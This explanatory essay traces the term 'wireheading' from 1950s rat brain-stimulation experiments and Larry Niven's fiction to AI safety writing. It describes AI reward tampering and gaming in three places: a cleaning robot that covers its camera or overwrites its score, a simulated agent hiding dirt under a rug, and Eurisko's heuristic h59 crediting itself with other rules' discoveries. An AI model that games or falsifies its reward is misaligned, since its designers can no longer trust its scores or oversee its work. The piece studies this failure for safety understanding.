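# "Wireheading": how a word from brain experiments and science fiction came to name an AI failure

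## Reward in reinforcement learning and what wireheading means

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is a failure in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work its designers wanted the signal to measure. The word came from science fiction about people who run an electric current into the reward centres of their brains. That fiction drew on experiments with rats in the 1950s. Whether stories about addicted humans are a good guide to machines depends on what reward is inside a machine, where it is simply a number.

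### How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Nobody shows it the right move. It tries things, and the score tells its learning algorithm how well they went. The program that makes the choices is the agent, and everything it deals with is its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes their exchange as a loop. At step *t* the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. One step later a reward R_{t+1} arrives, always a single number, along with the new state S_{t+1}, and the agent chooses again. The history of an agent is then a string of the form

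S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

If an action tends to come before high rewards, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that the action becomes more likely in similar situations. This change in behaviour is reinforcement. The algorithm works on the total over time, which in the simplest case is

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T,

where T is the last step, so an agent can learn to put up with a poor score now for the sake of a better one later. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns one point per can and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A trip to the charger earns nothing, yet a robot that learns from the total may still come to make the trip when its battery is low.

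Sutton and Barto base all this on what they call the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. Because the hypothesis concerns the number received, an agent that could change that number would seem to be serving its goal by doing so. The textbook rules this out by stipulation. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but the computation defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

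The textbook's rule is reasonable for mathematics and for most board games, but in a physical machine something has to compute the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that set out research problems about accidents in machine learning, points out that even the score of a board game has to exist in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act broadly enough could in principle reach them. The problem people call wireheading arises when the textbook's rule no longer holds.

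### A cleaning robot and four ways to score

Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate many of the problems they described. In a version of that example, the designers want a clean office and give the robot a camera. After every step, a small program checks the camera's picture and writes a number into the robot's memory: 1 if the picture shows no litter, 0 if it shows some. The learning algorithm reads the number from there.

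The robot can put the litter in a bin, push it under a rug, or hang a cloth over its camera, since a black picture shows no litter. If its software allows it, the robot can also overwrite the stored score with a number of its choice. In this invented example, a working day lasts 100 steps and each act takes the time given below. After the act, the robot collects a point for every remaining step.

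| What the robot does | Steps it takes | Litter still in the office | Reward for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins the litter | 40 | None | 60 |
| Pushes it under the rug | 15 | All of it | 85 |
| Covers the camera | 1 | All of it | 99 |
| Overwrites the stored score | 1 | All of it | Whatever it writes |

Honest work earns the robot the least reward. In the second and third rows, the program reads the picture and writes the number exactly as its designers told it to, and the robot can never collect more than 100. Only the last row has no upper limit on reward.

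Authors disagree about which of these acts count as wireheading. Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) begins by noting that people use the word for a few subtly different things. Usage has not settled since. Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) and Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) both still explain what they mean by it.

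The rug example has been tested in simulation. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a gridworld of 25 squares, with dirt on four of them and a bin on another. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor gave a point for every square that did not look dirty. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 for the policy that hid dirt and 23.9 for the one that carried it to the bin, but the first disposed of no dirt and the second disposed of an average of 3.6 of the four units.

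Osei then let an agent learn from the sensor alone, over 500 attempts of 40 steps each. It ended with a sensor score of 23, but 20 squares were already clean before it moved. It had used the rug twice and delivered nothing to the bin. The agent learned on a single fixed layout, where hiding dirt takes one action and delivering it takes several, so hiding it was easy to discover. Still, nobody had steered the agent towards the rug. The experiment did not test tampering with the camera or the stored score, because the toy world offered no way to alter either.

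### Objective, function, signal, policy

The table works because it keeps apart several things that ordinary talk about "what the robot is rewarded for" runs together.

The intended objective is what the designers want done. In the example, this is a clean office, and it is not encoded anywhere in the robot. The reward function is the rule used as a substitute for that objective, here the small program that turns a picture into 1 or 0. The reward signal is the number the learning algorithm receives, whether or not it is accurate. The policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose an action, such as rolling forward or lowering its arm, based on the picture.

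In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write the reward at time *t* as R_t = R(S_t; Θ), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. The settings Θ\* would reward exactly what the designers intend, while Θ_t are the settings in use at time *t*. The ordinary treatment of reinforcement learning has a single reward function, so it doesn't make this distinction. Having both lets us ask how far the reward function in use is from the intended one. The subscript *t* also allows the function in use to change during the agent's life, perhaps because of the agent's own actions.

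Designers create the gap between the objective and the reward function, usually because they have no choice. They cannot write "a clean office" in code, so they write a rule about a picture instead. A different rule tends to create a different gap. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for each mess it clears up may make messes in order to clear them. Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes a home robot that minimizes visible clutter by putting things in the wrong cabinets.

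The reward signal normally matches the reward function's output. If the program computes 1, the learning algorithm receives 1, so people who work on ordinary reinforcement learning can use "reward function" and "reward signal" interchangeably. The distinction matters once a robot can overwrite its stored score, because the program may keep computing 0 while the learning algorithm reads 1,000.

The policy is the easiest of the four to misdescribe. High reward changes the policy, but the changed policy does not necessarily aim at reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewarding a machine for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognize and seek out trash, which is different from making the machine want reward. Much of the later dispute is about whether he is right. "This behaviour earned reward" and "this agent wants reward" are separate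 claims, and evidence for the first is often weak evidence for the second.

### During training and afterwards

It also matters whether the robot covers its camera during training, when reward arrives at every step and the learning algorithm keeps changing the policy. If the robot puts a cloth over the lens, it receives a series of high rewards, which make it more likely to cover the lens again. Trial and error can strengthen only what the robot has already done, so a robot that never happened to block its camera would not learn to do so this way. A robot that could predict the consequences of actions it had never tried might work out, without any practice, that blocking the camera brings high rewards.

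After training, the designers may freeze the policy and ship the robot. The robot then stops learning, and there may no longer be a reward function running. If it hangs a cloth over its camera now, no reward reinforces the act. Either the act is a habit left over from training, or the policy has come to pursue a goal that covering the camera serves. Someone watching the robot could not tell which explanation is correct.

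Everitt and colleagues model what they call online learning, in which an agent learns while it acts, in the same world that produces its reward. The worry is clearest in this setting. Designers often separate the two, gathering experience first and learning from it later. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply there in some form, but they do not work out how.

Present-day AI systems are even further from the textbook loop. Dharna and colleagues describe how developers first train foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems, to reproduce patterns in vast amounts of internet data, and then use reinforcement learning to teach them particular skills such as mathematics and programming. The policy has therefore learned a great deal before it receives its first reward, presumably some of it from people's writing about machines that seize their own reward.

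### Who is wireheading whom

One more ambiguity has little to do with engineering. The word "wireheading" has three subjects, and authors move between them with little notice.

In the oldest sense of the word, wireheading means a person stimulating their own brain to feel pleasure. The *Wireheading* entry at LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, begins with this sense, which raises ethical questions about human happiness, such as whether a population in permanent bliss, fed and looked after by robots, would be missing anything of value.

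In AI writing, wireheading more often means a machine seizing control of its own reward. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading*, an explainer for newcomers, compares it to something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter that shows how satisfied the agent is. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, an article in *AI Magazine*, describes the same thing more literally, as an agent that intervenes "in the provision of its own reward".

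An AI could also wirehead people instead of itself. The LessWrong entry describes an AI whose makers simply told it to increase human happiness, and which therefore stimulates people's brains, possibly without their consent. AISafety.info suggests heroin as a cheaper method. Such an AI need not tamper with its own reward signal, because it is pursuing a badly chosen goal by acting on people's nervous systems. The cleaning robot would be doing the same if it left its camera and memory alone and drugged the office staff until they no longer minded the litter.

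The two machine cases can overlap. When a person supplies the reward, by pressing a button or filling in a rating, that person is part of the reward mechanism, and Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent could then have an incentive to coerce or harm the person to get a better score. The two cases are still different failures. This report is about machines that take control of their own reward. It discusses human wireheads because the word and the image behind it came from them, and machines that wirehead people mainly because they are a source of confusion.

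### What a good name would do

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong remarks that people are fairly clear about what it means for a human to wirehead and asks what it could mean for an AI. Another question is whether borrowing the word, and with it the image of the wirehead, has helped or hindered people's thinking about this failure in machines.

A name is useful if it helps people draw important distinctions and correctly predict what systems will do. The robot's three failures need different fixes. If it hides litter under the rug, the designers can rewrite the reward function so that only litter in the bin earns a point. If it covers the camera, they may need a second camera that it cannot reach. If it overwrites the score, they have to stop it from changing its own memory. An engineer who hears only that the robot "wireheaded" does not know which fix is needed.

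It is harder to judge how well the comparison with addiction predicts an AI's behavior. AISafety.info notes that an AI which had set its reward to the maximum might simply stop doing anything, which could be harmless, or might act to prevent anyone from interfering. Readers will expect an idle machine or a dangerous one depending on whether they picture an addict slumped in a chair or one guarding a supply.

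## What the brain stimulation experiments found

The picture of the addict goes back to a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. In late 1953, Peter Milner, a graduate student there, was teaching James Olds, a psychologist who knew little about the brain, how to implant electrodes in rats. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), they were aiming at a region of the midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and put his first electrode much too far forward.

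Olds let the rat wander an open area and pressed a button to send a brief shock down the wire. Researchers at Yale had recently found places in the brain where a shock drove animals away. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from the University of Michigan, Olds more or less expected the same, so he shocked the rat whenever it approached one of the corners. The rat kept going back to that corner.

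HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces part of Olds's 1956 *Scientific American* article about this. By the second day, the experimenters could steer the rat to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stop there, never continuing to the food. At this stage the experimenters controlled the current, and the rat did not yet have a lever.

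### The 1954 experiment

To measure the effect, Milner built a box with a lever that let a rat switch on the current itself. Olds and Milner (1954) introduced this method, called intracranial self-stimulation, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. They used 15 rats, with electrodes in different positions. On each day of testing, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. They divided the time into 30-second periods and calculated the share in which the rat responded at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

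The half-hour without current was the control. The rat, box and lever stayed the same, and the lever never delivered food, so a drop in pressing had to come from the loss of the current. Afterwards Olds and Milner killed the rats and examined their brains under a microscope to find where each electrode had been. The table gives results for some of the sites, as reported in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students.

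| Electrode site | Rats | Periods with a response, current on | Periods with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area, near the middle of the brain, gave the clearest result. Olds and Milner thought that current there might control an animal's behaviour more powerfully than any reward experimenters had used before. Current in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, apparently had the opposite effect, and the rats left the lever alone until it stopped delivering current. Several of the results each come from a single animal. The measure is crude, since a rat that pressed twice a minute could score as high as one that pressed every second.

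The rats pressed often while the current was on but gave up quickly once it was off. The first rat that Olds put in the box pressed about once every five seconds. After half an hour he cut the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One shock delivered without a press was enough to start it pressing again.

### How hard the rats worked

Olds went on to map the brain and test what rats would do to get stimulation, and he reviewed the results in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). In an early survey, he and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes in rats' brains more or less at random. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 points and avoided the current at 11, while at the remaining 29 it made no difference.

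Even without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening and the rat stepped on it to look out. After that, it pressed about five times an hour or less. With a rewarding current, it pressed 200 or more times in the first hour. At the best sites, the rate was around 5,000 an hour in the posterior hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and as high as 7,000 in part of the midbrain.

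These numbers are so high partly because of the equipment. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and holding the pedal down did not extend it, so the rat had to let go and press again for more.

Olds considered whether the pressing was merely a compulsion that set in when a rat was shut in a small box. To test this, he had hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. The first run of each day mattered most, because the rats had not yet felt any current that day. That run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. By the end, they were running as fast as rats that ran for food.

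Another test measured how much pain a rat would accept to get the stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Olds turned up the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats running for food after a day without any. He estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as 24 hours' hunger.

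At some sites, the rats' appetite for current had limits. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access to the current for one hour or all 24. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not tire of the current in this way. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

### The rat that starved

*Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a caption from the textbook publisher Macmillan, reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest. The popular version of these experiments, in which the rat presses until it dies, is further from the record. So is a teaching sheet hosted by ENS Lyon, a French university, in which a rat with electrodes in its septal area stimulates itself without stopping, even to eat. The sheet calls this exactly what happens with drugs.

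Olds's rat stopped to sleep after 26 hours. The rats that starved came from other experiments, which limited when they could eat. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one bar for food and another for brain stimulation. Both bars were available together, but only for a limited period each day. Some rats pressed for stimulation instead of food, to the point of starvation.

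The feeding timetable matters because it made the rat's preference for current over food fatal. A rat that always chooses current when both are in front of it can still survive if food is available around the clock, because it can press until it is exhausted, sleep, and eat when the urge to press has weakened. If the food is removed when the session ends, the same preference kills it. It is still remarkable that a starving animal did not take food within reach. But the finding doesn't show that a rat with a lever and a constant supply of food would press itself to death, and the popular version obscures this by leaving out the limit on when the rat could eat.

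Olds found that hunger made rats press the lever faster at some electrode sites, and the male sex hormone did so at others. One castrated rat stopped pressing when its hormone level fell and started again after a hormone injection. The current seems to have stimulated several ordinary appetites, and how strongly the rats sought it depended on which appetite the electrode had reached.

### People with electrodes

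In the 1950s and 1960s, several doctors put electrodes into the brains of patients, who, unlike rats, could describe what the current felt like. According to the Michigan review, the patients' reports were not extensive. Current along the pathways that rats worked hardest to stimulate produced "extreme euphoria". In areas where rats pressed more slowly, it relieved pain and brought a sense of well-being. Several patients with electrodes towards the front of the brain said that they wanted to marry the investigator.

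The best-known of these doctors was Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans. In 1972 he described a patient he called B-19, who used a portable stimulator. The man reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and whenever the staff took the unit away, he protested and pleaded to press it a few more times. People who write about wireheading often cite this case, and the man's behavior does resemble that of the rats.

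The experiment is also ethically notorious because B-19 was a gay man and Heath was using the current to try to make him heterosexual. Critics have called early brain stimulation research of this kind dubious even by the standards of its time. B-19's reports are also weaker evidence because he was a psychiatric patient describing his feelings to the doctor who controlled both his treatment and the switch.

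Heath's earlier paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), reported on two patients who could stimulate their own brains, and concluded that people will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. If that is true of people, who can say why they press, then a high rate of pressing in a rat is poor evidence that the rat is enjoying itself.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) gives the most detailed account of compulsion. The patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a stimulator she could adjust herself. The current gave her erotic sensations. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic sore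 on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years covered by the report, she also had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case established a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation, though a single case can't show how common such an addiction would be. The woman knew what the stimulator was for and, unlike the rats in the experiments, frequently tampered with it to get a stronger current than its makers allowed.

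### Wanting without liking

Norgren explains that researchers spoke of pleasure because psychologists in the 1950s equated reinforcement with reward, and reward with pleasure. If an electrode reinforced pressing, they concluded that it was in a "pleasure centre". Olds used the phrase in the title of his *Scientific American* article, and people kept using it.

Feeding experiments gave an early reason for doubt. The leading theory of the time held that rewards work by relieving a need, as eating relieves hunger. Olds already had evidence against this theory, since his rats worked to add stimulation rather than to end it. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every animal that began to eat when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate. Since the current sent the animals to their food, its effect seems more like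 appetite than the satisfaction after a meal.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later developed this possibility systematically in *Parsing Reward*. They argued that "wanting" and "liking" depend on different brain systems and that one can occur without the other. Wanting is the pull that makes an animal pursue something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. According to Econlib (2006), an economics site, dopamine has more to do with wanting, and the brain's own opioids have more to do with liking.

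To test such a claim, researchers need a measure of liking that does not depend on how hard an animal works, so they use its facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste something good and gape when they taste something bad. A very salty solution makes them gape, but a rat that is short of salt licks its lips at the same solution. Researchers at the University of Michigan used this measure to see what happened when they interfered with one system at a time. When they disabled liking, the rats ate as much as before but stopped licking their lips. When they disabled wanting, the rats made little effort to get food but seemed to enjoy it when they received it.

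On this view, the rat pressing the lever may have wanted the stimulation intensely while feeling little or no pleasure from it. The human reports fit this only in part. Portenoy's patient seems to have wanted the current long after it had stopped doing her any good, but B-19 said that he felt pleasure. There is no strong reason to think that every electrode produced the same mixture of wanting and pleasure.

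The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the distinction between wanting and liking to LessWrong by asking whether wireheads are happy. He pointed out that someone could find a black-market surgeon, have the operation, and end up with no happiness and a desperate wish to keep the current running. He also argued that economists, who infer people's preferences from their choices, measure wanting and miss liking. One reader objected that he had used "utility" to mean both a number that represents what someone chooses and the happiness that utilitarians want to increase, and Alexander accepted the criticism. The same mistake is easy to make with machines, since one can describe everything a program's reward does without assuming that the program likes it.

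### Dopamine as a correction

Another line of work linked dopamine to learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with a rule from reinforcement learning. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light and no longer at the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing briefly dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

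This is the pattern of a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If the juice is worth 1, the sums are:

Before learning, a reward of 1 arrives when 0 was expected. The difference is +1, so the expectation rises. After learning, the expected reward is also 1, so the difference is 0 and the expectation stays the same.

The monkey drinks the same juice on both occasions and presumably enjoys it both times, yet the burst occurs only on the first. That is hard to square with dopamine as a simple measure of pleasure. To explain why the burst moves to the light, the rule has to include changes in what the animal expects. In the notation of the learning loop, the error is

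δ = R_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t),

where V(S) is the total reward that the learner expects from state S onwards. When the light comes on unannounced, no juice has arrived, but the expected total jumps from 0 to 1. The error is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1.

The theory suggests why the rats pressed so persistently for the current. Natural rewards stop causing an error once the animal has learned to expect them. If an electrode sets off dopamine on every press, whatever the rat expects, then every press registers as better than expected and the learning never levels off. This explanation is probably too simple, since recordings suggest that the current mainly excites other nerve fibres, which then act on the dopamine neurons. The theory also does not easily explain why Olds's rat gave up after about seven presses without current, since a habit strengthened by every press might have lasted much longer.

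Researchers have also not agreed that dopamine's main role is in learning. Mice that lacked dopamine could learn and remember a fairly simple task but seemed to have trouble acting on what they had learned, which fits Berridge and Robinson's account better. Dopamine may well contribute to both learning and motivation.

The prediction error complicates the comparison with machines in a way that the word "wireheading" hides. The cleaning robot's learning algorithm compares the stored score with the predicted score and calculates a correction. A current that imitates dopamine may be more like a false correction than a false score, and none of the robot's four ways of earning points involved falsifying the correction.

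### Who fitted the wire

The experimenters, not the rats, set up the link between the pedal and the reward system. They opened the rats' skulls, chose where the electrodes went and connected the pedal to the current. A rat first stepped on the pedal because it was looking out of the box, and the current made it more likely to step there again. If Olds had wired up a different pedal, the rat would have learned to press that one. The rat did not need to understand that its brain contained a reward system, let alone plan how to reach it.

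By the fourth day in the maze, rats ran straight to the pedal before they had felt any current that day, so they were not only twitching in response to it. Olds took this to mean that they were running to a goal. They may have expected the current and wanted it, or they may have learned a series of turns triggered by the sight of the maze. Running times cannot show which explanation is right. There is a similar uncertainty in the later dispute about whether trained machines aim at reward. Under either explanation, the rats came to seek the current because they had already received it.

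Portenoy's patient could reason about her stimulator, and she tampered with it. But her craving, too, began only after a surgeon implanted the electrode. The characters in Larry Niven's science fiction who buy themselves an implant choose the current before they have ever felt it, which no rat in these experiments could do.

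## From Larry Niven's stories to AI writing

Owen Jennison, the dead man in Niven's detective story "The Organleggers", at first looks like one of those buyers. The story is set in 2123, and Niven published it in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969. It came out again that year in a collection, under the title "Death by Ecstasy", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging*.

In the story's opening lines, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, Jennison's rent is two weeks late and nobody has seen him for many weeks, but his building manager needs a judge's permit before he can use his passkey. Inside, Jennison is sitting in his armchair, grinning. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), he starved to death, smiling the whole time.

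Jennison had become a "current" addict. According to the Larry Niven Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, a current addict has a wire that runs from the back of the head to the brain's pleasure centre, and plugs it into a transformer called a droud. People in Niven's future have little sympathy for current addicts, because everyone who has the operation knows that addiction will follow. The detective, Gil Hamilton, used to mine asteroids with Jennison and can't believe his friend would choose to die this way. He is right, because somebody who wanted Jennison dead had made him an addict and left him no way to escape.

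Someone else implanted Jennison's wire, just as Olds implanted the rats' electrodes. The murder plot works only because so many people in that world choose to have the operation that one more dead addict raises no suspicion.

Niven came back to the idea in his *Ringworld* novels. In *Ringworld*, a device called the tasp stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. Characters regard using it without consent as a violation. In *The Ringworld Engineers*, the hero, Louis Wu, is a wirehead trying to quit. WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)* notes that he is the only addict in the series known to have recovered. Wireheads usually die from neglecting their basic needs, in such numbers that evolution begins to select against people who lack self-control.

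Spider Robinson, another American writer, took up the subject in "God Is an Iron", published in *Omni* magazine in May 1979. He reworked the story as the second chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982). One of the main characters, Karen Scholz, has tried to kill herself by leaving the current on permanently, so that it would override her desire for food and drink.

### What the stories added to the rats

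Unlike the rats, Niven's addicts know in advance what they are paying for and what it will do to them. Their addiction therefore raises questions about their character, not just their brains, and other people in the stories can blame them for it.

The fiction also supplied the bliss. A rat's pressing can't show that it enjoys the current, but Jennison's grin leaves no doubt.

The picture of the wirehead as blissful, idle and wasting away also comes more from Niven's stories than from the laboratory. Olds's rats had to keep pressing a lever, whereas a fictional wirehead plugs in once and sits there. Rats starved only in experiments that limited when they could eat, but in the stories wireheads usually starve to death.

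*Wirehead* also has a meaning in programmers' slang that is unrelated to the AI one. The Jargon File, a glossary of that slang, defines a wirehead as someone who is good with communications hardware or local networks, and gives science fiction as the term's probable source.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

A year after *Mindkiller*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat reported that one of his programs had found a way to score well without doing anything useful. He called this a kind of "finessing" of the program's evaluation mechanism.

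Lenat had built the program, Eurisko, in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. It relied on heuristics, rules of thumb for what to try next, and it could write new heuristics and alter existing ones. Every heuristic had a score called its Worth. One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, h59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, about as high as a score could go.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) reproduces Lenat's account of h59. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but puzzled, because they couldn't see what h59 was doing that was so good. They monitored it and eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high Worth, h59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

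Suppose ten heuristics each make one good conjecture. An accurate record gives each of them one credit. If an eleventh heuristic makes no conjectures but adds its name to all ten, it gets ten credits and appears ten times as useful as any of the others. A program that relies most on its highest-rated heuristics will then use the eleventh more and more.

The scoring rule worked properly, but the record it counted from was false, so h59 was more like the cleaning robot that covers its camera than the one that overwrites its score. Eurisko generated many rules and favoured those that scored well, as h59 did, and there is no reason to think that h59 wanted a high Worth.

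Lenat found it hard to prevent this sort of thing because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This fits the requirement in Sutton and Barto's textbook that the computation of reward be beyond the agent's control. To stop h59, though, the protection would have to cover the list of discoverers, which h59 had altered.

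Another problem was that one of Eurisko's heuristics was to delete all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible. Luckily, it was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko deleted. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes another recollection by Lenat, who would leave the program running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

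Yampolskiy also counts this as wireheading. Like Jennison, the program was idle, but its score for making no errors was accurate. The fault was in the standard, which Eurisko had rewritten to suit an easier task.

### Three terms in a glossary

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* (released in June 2001) for the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with AI far more capable than people. It is about how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while rewriting its own code. It uses "supergoal" for what an AI values for its own sake and "subgoal" for anything it values as a means to something else.

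In the glossary's entry for "wirehead", Yudkowsky credits Niven's "Death by Ecstasy", mentions Robinson's *Mindkiller* as another story on the subject, and defines three terms for use in AI.

Yudkowsky calls an AI a "wirehead AI" when it comes to value some indicator of success instead of its original supergoal. He uses "wirehead fallacy" for the belief that any sufficiently intelligent mind must value pleasure above everything else. The "wirehead problem" is any failure in which an internal indicator becomes the goal the system actually pursues. He also uses this term for any failure in which part of the system cheats by assigning value to itself, and gives Eurisko as the example.

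A wirehead AI is a possible failure in a machine, while the wirehead fallacy is an error in people's reasoning about machines. One of the early texts to apply the word to AI therefore used it both to warn about a real failure and to criticize treating machines as if they were human. The second use has largely disappeared, and people who now say that an AI might wirehead rarely mean that somebody is making a mistake about pleasure.

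The definition of the wirehead problem is also very broad. It covers both an AI that comes to pursue its own success counter, and so has the wrong goal, and Eurisko, in which the rule h59 put its name on other rules' discoveries. Eurisko's goal stayed the same, and a designer could fix the record-keeping without changing the program's purpose.

Yudkowsky may not have been the first person to use the word this way. He says that people often raised the underlying objection, and that he is trying to end a conversation he keeps having. A draft had been circulating since April 2001 among transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology. They read a lot of science fiction, and some of them could easily have made the connection before he did.

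It is also unclear who first printed "wirehead" in fiction. Yudkowsky says that Niven called the habit "wireheading" in "Death by Ecstasy", but he cites a 1995 reprint. The Larry Niven Wiki cites the same 1995 volume and *The Ringworld Engineers* for the word. Neither book shows whether the term was in the version of the story that *Galaxy* printed in 1969.

### Why an AI might refuse the wire

The argument Yudkowsky wanted to answer is roughly that every system with goals needs some way to tell when it has achieved one. On this argument, the code that registers success will matter more to the system than the goal itself, so a clever enough system will trigger that code directly instead of pursuing the goal.

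The first of his several replies was that people have an automatic system of pleasure and pain because it evolved before they could reason. An AI could do without one. If it tripped on a banana peel, it could work out which of its habits led it to stop watching the floor, and weaken those habits. It could likewise register success as an ordinary thought, without anything like pleasure.

He also thought the argument proved too much. According to the argument, a mind must confuse success with the counter that records it, and so would fill whole solar systems with memory to store a bigger number. But if that confusion is inevitable, it has no obvious stopping point, and the mind ought to confuse the counter with its belief about the counter too. It would then need only to believe that the number was large, without building any memory to store it.

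This is a good reply to the claim that every mind must wirehead, but it does not show that none will. A programmer can write a system whose goal is a particular counter, and that system has no need to move on to its beliefs about the counter or to anything else.

Yudkowsky's last point, which he considered the most subtle, is that a mind makes decisions by judging the futures it expects against the goals it has now. An AI that wants people to be well might consider a change that would flood it with signals of success. It would predict a future in which it is highly satisfied and people are no better off. That future is a failure by its present goals, so its reaction would be "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!"

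The argument works only if the AI's present goals are about people and not about the signal. If the AI already wants a high number, the same reasoning leads it to wirehead. Yudkowsky was describing a design he hoped someone would build, and he accepted that it could go wrong. He allowed that an AI might be more likely to end up valuing something inside itself than an arbitrary object outside, because a malfunction is more likely to involve the machine's own parts.

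Later in the document, Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat's protected code was a good solution for Eurisko and would probably work for the early stages of any AI. But it couldn't be permanent, because an AI that was improving itself would eventually need to improve the system that held its goals. He proposed starting with a ban on any change that referred explicitly to the goal system, then relaxing the ban as the AI got better at predicting what a change would do.

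That requires the AI to distinguish a goal from the stored representation of the goal. Someone who refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence is not reasoning in a circle, even though he uses his frontal lobes to decide. Similarly, an AI can protect the memory that holds a goal because losing it would leave the work undone. But suppose the AI has a subgoal with a 90 per cent chance of leading to its goal, and treats a higher estimate as an achievement. It could then change the recorded 90 per cent to 100 without making the goal any more likely.

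### From Niven back to the rats

By 2008, other writers were tracing the word to a different origin. That March, Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, spoke at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he introduces "wireheading" as a danger "that many people are worried about" and, without mentioning Niven, says the name comes from the rats with wires in their pleasure centres.

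Yudkowsky had defined the AI term in print seven years earlier, so Omohundro did not coin it, and he presented it as something his audience might already know. He contributed a clear example, a chess-playing robot that keeps a register of how many games it has won. If its designers tell it to make the number in the register as big as possible, it doesn't need to play chess, because a small sub-program can raise the number. He argued that the problem goes away if they define its goal as winning games.

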